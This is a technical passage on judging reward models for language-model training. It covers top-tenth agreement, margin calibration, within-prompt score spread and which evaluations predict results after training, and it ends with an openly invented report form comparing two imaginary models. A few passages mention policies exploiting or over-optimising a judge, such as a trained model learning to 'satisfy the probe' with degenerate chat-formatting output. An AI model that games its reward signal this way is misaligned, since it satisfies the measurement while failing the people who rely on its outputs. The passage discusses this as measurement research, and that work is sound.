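In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported top-tenth agreement as well as correlation. They wanted to infer what objective a language model had learned in training from its responses alone. They collected responses from the model before and after reinforcement learning, then trained a new reward function to pick out the trained model's response from a set of candidates. To check the method, they applied it to models trained on a known reward and compared the reconstructed reward with the known one.

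| Known reward | Pearson r | Pairwise accuracy | Top-tenth agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The pairwise accuracies are close to what the formula gives for these correlations. Top-tenth agreement is much higher than the 63 to 71 percent that normally distributed scores would produce. Either the reconstruction is more accurate at the top than elsewhere, or the scores are far from normal, perhaps because responses from before and after training form two separate groups. In both cases, readers who saw only the correlation would have underestimated agreement in the top tenth. These figures measure how well one reward function copies another, so they aren't evidence that either one agrees with human judgment.

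Margin calibration tests whether the gaps between predicted scores are the right size. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-point gap means an 88 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The tester groups pairs by gap and counts how often people prefer the higher-scoring response in each group. If they prefer it only 70 percent of the time at a two-point gap, the gap should have been 0.85, so the reward model's gaps are about 2.4 times as large as they should be. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect this error, which matters in reinforcement learning because gaps that are too large weaken the KL penalty.

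Malik and colleagues also score margins on the RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers, by checking whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct ones. For example, if the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model might give "red" 3.0, "green" 2.2 and "brown" 1.9. Both correct answers score above the incorrect one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is 0.8, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.3. Training on these scores would reward a model more for changing its answer from "green" to "red" than for changing it from "brown" to "green".

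A high average score doesn't guarantee good margins. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' tests, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on the questions with several correct answers. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averaged 80.5 but scored 90.6 on those questions.

### Which measurements predict results after training

Training a language model with each reward model is the most reliable way to compare them, but it takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that predict the outcome with less compute.

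Frick and colleagues tested this with human judges. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored the responses. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random from the ranking. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model to favour the better response in each pair. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models in a blind test and cast 12,190 votes.

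Pairwise accuracy against human preferences best predicted how well the trained models performed. Spearman and Kendall rank correlations had almost no predictive value, but they compared rankings of whole language models, so this result isn't evidence against correlating scores for individual responses.

Frick and colleagues calculated each reward model's accuracy separately for categories of prompt such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. A reward model's lower category scores correlated more strongly with the final votes than its average did, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. They suggest that a model in training can exploit a weakness in any one category. With only nine reward models, though, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96.

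The reward models' popularity and benchmark results were a poor guide to how well they worked in training. All nine were popular and had done well on the original RewardBench, yet four of them produced a model rated slightly lower than the untrained Llama. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced the lowest-rated model. These four differences were within the margin of error, but there was no sign that training with these reward models had helped.

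In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues (2025) built ten reward models by flipping labels in the training data. They found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the regret of the policy trained with it.

How the reward model is used may explain part of the disagreement. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2, which are mostly accuracies, with results from two uses of reward models. For best-of-16, they used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 responses by the same language model on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87.

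Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Very low benchmark scores were associated with worse results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar language models, about as good as one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. They used the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any decline later in training. Differences between the reward models might have been larger at a fixed stopping point.

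Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this in reinforcement learning. They had started from a different version of the base model than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the top model on the benchmark.

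Neither Frick and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues tested R² on individual responses or top-tenth agreement as a predictor. The support for reporting these two measurements comes from the theory and the best-of-n experiments, with no comparable evidence from training runs.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

DPO in Frick and colleagues' experiment used only the order of the reward-model scores. Reinforcement learning also uses their size, so a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy can still provide a poor training signal.

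*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains why. Policy-gradient updates depend on the gap between each response's score and the current average, so if all the likely responses to a prompt have nearly the same score, the update is close to zero. Let V be the variance of predicted scores among the starting model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The paper proves that the time training needs to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

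V^(−1/3)

when everything else, such as the KL penalty and the maximum response length, stays the same. This holds for the actual score as well as the predicted one. If the standard deviation within prompts falls to an eighth, V falls to a sixty-fourth and the minimum time becomes four times as long.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the actual score far more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model ranks at most 2/N of response pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible responses. A reward model reaches 2/N if it scores the best response well above the others and reverses the order of the rest. With 100 possible responses, it ranks only 2 percent of pairs correctly, but its scores still direct training to the best response. The proof uses a simplified language model that adjusts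 the probability of each response separately.

Spread also depends on which language model wrote the responses. A reward model can separate one model's responses clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's, so the tester should measure spread on responses from the reference policy. To compare reward models, the tester should first divide each one's scores by their overall standard deviation. Otherwise, multiplying every score by ten would look like an improvement.

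*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a real example. The judges decided whether a response to a science question met each criterion in a rubric. Some were "probes", small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and output a probability. Another was an ordinary language model that wrote out its verdicts. The researchers first measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses. They then used each type of judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o score the trained models' answers to 100 new questions.

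| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test (macro-F1) | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6-billion-parameter probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4-billion-parameter probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to criteria that GPT-4o judged met and unmet, and its maximum is 1. The model scored 0.232 before training, and training with each of the five judges improved it. But the judge with the highest agreement on the fixed test produced the worst of the five trained models, and the judge with the lowest agreement produced the second best.

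Xie and colleagues measured how much each judge's scores varied within groups of four responses to the same question late in training. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005 for the 8-billion-parameter probe, 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for written verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave all four responses more than 0.95 in every group, so its scores barely distinguished better responses from worse ones. Some training algorithms divide the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which enlarges tiny differences without making them more accurate.

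Xie and colleagues suggest the lack of spread as a possible explanation, but their evidence is weak. They examined only eight groups per judge, all from step 800, when they also evaluated the trained models. By then, the scores may have flattened because the model had learned to satisfy the probe. One of its responses contained repeated fragments of chat formatting and got a 0 from GPT-4o, which looks more like over-optimisation than slow learning. Measuring the spread before training and at each later check would help distinguish the two explanations.

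The fixed test was also easier than the judge's task in training. For each question, the test paired a reference answer from the dataset with one answer from a language model, whereas in training the judge compared four answers from the same model. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other language models to the test, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741.

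### Setting a minimum for each measurement

An average over several measurements can hide a failure in one of them. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each.

In *AgentOmnia*, Huawei Cloud's post-training team (2026) used a rule of this kind to select training examples for an AI agent. A stronger model attempted difficult tasks, sometimes with hidden hints about the solution, and the team wanted to train the agent on the stronger model's successful attempts. Each attempt had to meet the task's own criteria and then pass three more checks: the reasoning had no unexplained jumps, it didn't contradict itself, and every step relied only on information that the agent would also have. The team discarded any attempt that failed even one check.

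The third check caught attempts that relied on a fact from the hidden hints, which the other checks could miss if the answer was right and the reasoning was clear and consistent. On planning and optimisation tasks, 98.0 percent of attempts made without hints passed this check, compared with 92.0 percent of those made with hints. If the checks had been averaged into one score, good marks on the other criteria could have kept the extra failures in the training data.

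These checks apply to single attempts, but a developer can use the same rule for a reward model. The developer should choose the minimums based on the intended use, before seeing the results.

### A report form with invented figures

The form below compares two imaginary reward models, A and B, using invented figures. The test has 500 held-out prompts in four subjects, with four responses to each from the reference policy. Each response's actual score is the average of three human ratings from 1 to 5. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.75. The tester fitted a straight-line mapping for each model on separate prompts.

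| Measurement (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled R² (95% interval) | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) |
| Pooled R² corrected for label noise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Between-prompt r | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Within-prompt r | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise accuracy within prompts | 72% | 58% |
| Lowest pairwise accuracy in any subject | 68% | 52% |
| Share preferred when the model predicts 80% | 78% | 63% |
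| Within-prompt spread ÷ overall spread of predicted scores | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Recovery in best-of-4 | 62% | 23% |
| Gain from best-of-4, in rating points | 0.42 (0.38 to 0.46) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) |
| Gain from keeping the top 30%, in rating points | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.54) | 0.51 (0.42 to 0.60) |
| Prompts with at least one response in the top 30% | 65% | 44% |
| Top-tenth agreement | 22% | 36% |
| Top tenth by predicted score: mean error | −0.25 | 0.02 |
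| Top tenth by predicted score: residual spread | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Top tenth by predicted score: slope (95% interval) | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.4) |

The developer set these minimums before the test:

- For best-of-4, a gain of 0.25 rating points, because generating four responses costs about four times as much as generating one.
- For filtering, a gain of 0.30 points over random selection.
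- For long reinforcement learning, a pairwise accuracy of 65 percent in every subject and a slope in the top tenth that is clearly above zero.

| Use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | Pass | Fail |
| Filtering | Pass | Pass |
| Long reinforcement learning | Fail | Fail |

Model A passes for best-of-4 because the lower end of the interval for its gain, 0.38 points, is above the minimum. Its poor results in the top tenth don't change this, because the tester measured the gain on the responses A selected from each group of four, so the figure already includes any mistakes at the top. A developer who later wanted to use best-of-64 would need a new test.

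Model B has the same R² but fails for best-of-4. It is good at predicting which prompts get well-rated responses but barely distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. It is right about only 58 percent of pairs, and the upper end of the interval for its gain is 0.20 points.

For filtering, B's information about prompts is useful, and both models pass. B's gain is slightly higher, though the intervals overlap. But B keeps at least one response for only 44 percent of prompts, versus A's 65 percent, because it tends to accept or reject all four responses to a prompt together. Before using B, the developer should check whether its filter removes most of the questions on any subject or most of the harder questions. If it does, A is the better choice despite its lower gain.

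Model A is unsuitable for long reinforcement learning because it is unreliable on the tenth of responses it scores highest. If scores were normally distributed, an overall r of 0.55 would give a top-tenth agreement of about 35 percent, but A's is 22 percent. A overrates the responses in its top tenth by 0.25 points on average. Within that group, the interval for the slope includes zero, so a higher predicted score doesn't reliably go with a higher rating. Training would make these responses more common. The developer could collect more labels at the top of the range, retrain A, and test it again on new prompts.

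Model B has no such problem in its top tenth, but it fails on pairwise accuracy, and its small within-prompt spread would probably also slow training. Even if a model met both minimums, the developer would need to measure it again during training.

### Why no R-squared threshold works for every use

Both models would have passed a threshold of 0.25 for all three uses and failed a threshold of 0.35 for all three, although each is good enough for at least one. No other threshold would fix this, because A and B have the same R², so they would both pass or both fail.

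R² also depends on how reliable the labels are. If the developer had paid for one rating per response instead of three, the reliability would have been 0.5 and both models' R² about 0.20. The models would have been just as useful, but they would no longer have met a threshold of 0.25.

The gain in points also depends on the reference policy. Model B recovers 23 percent of the possible gain in best-of-4, which is 0.15 points with this policy. With a policy whose responses to each prompt varied twice as much in quality, the same 23 percent would be about 0.31 points, and B would pass.

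Stronger optimisation raises the required r² further. The minimum r² in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem rises with n, but it assumes the worst case, so it isn't a suitable threshold either. Developers can avoid these problems by instead setting a minimum gain in rating points, measured at the n or filtering rate they plan to use.
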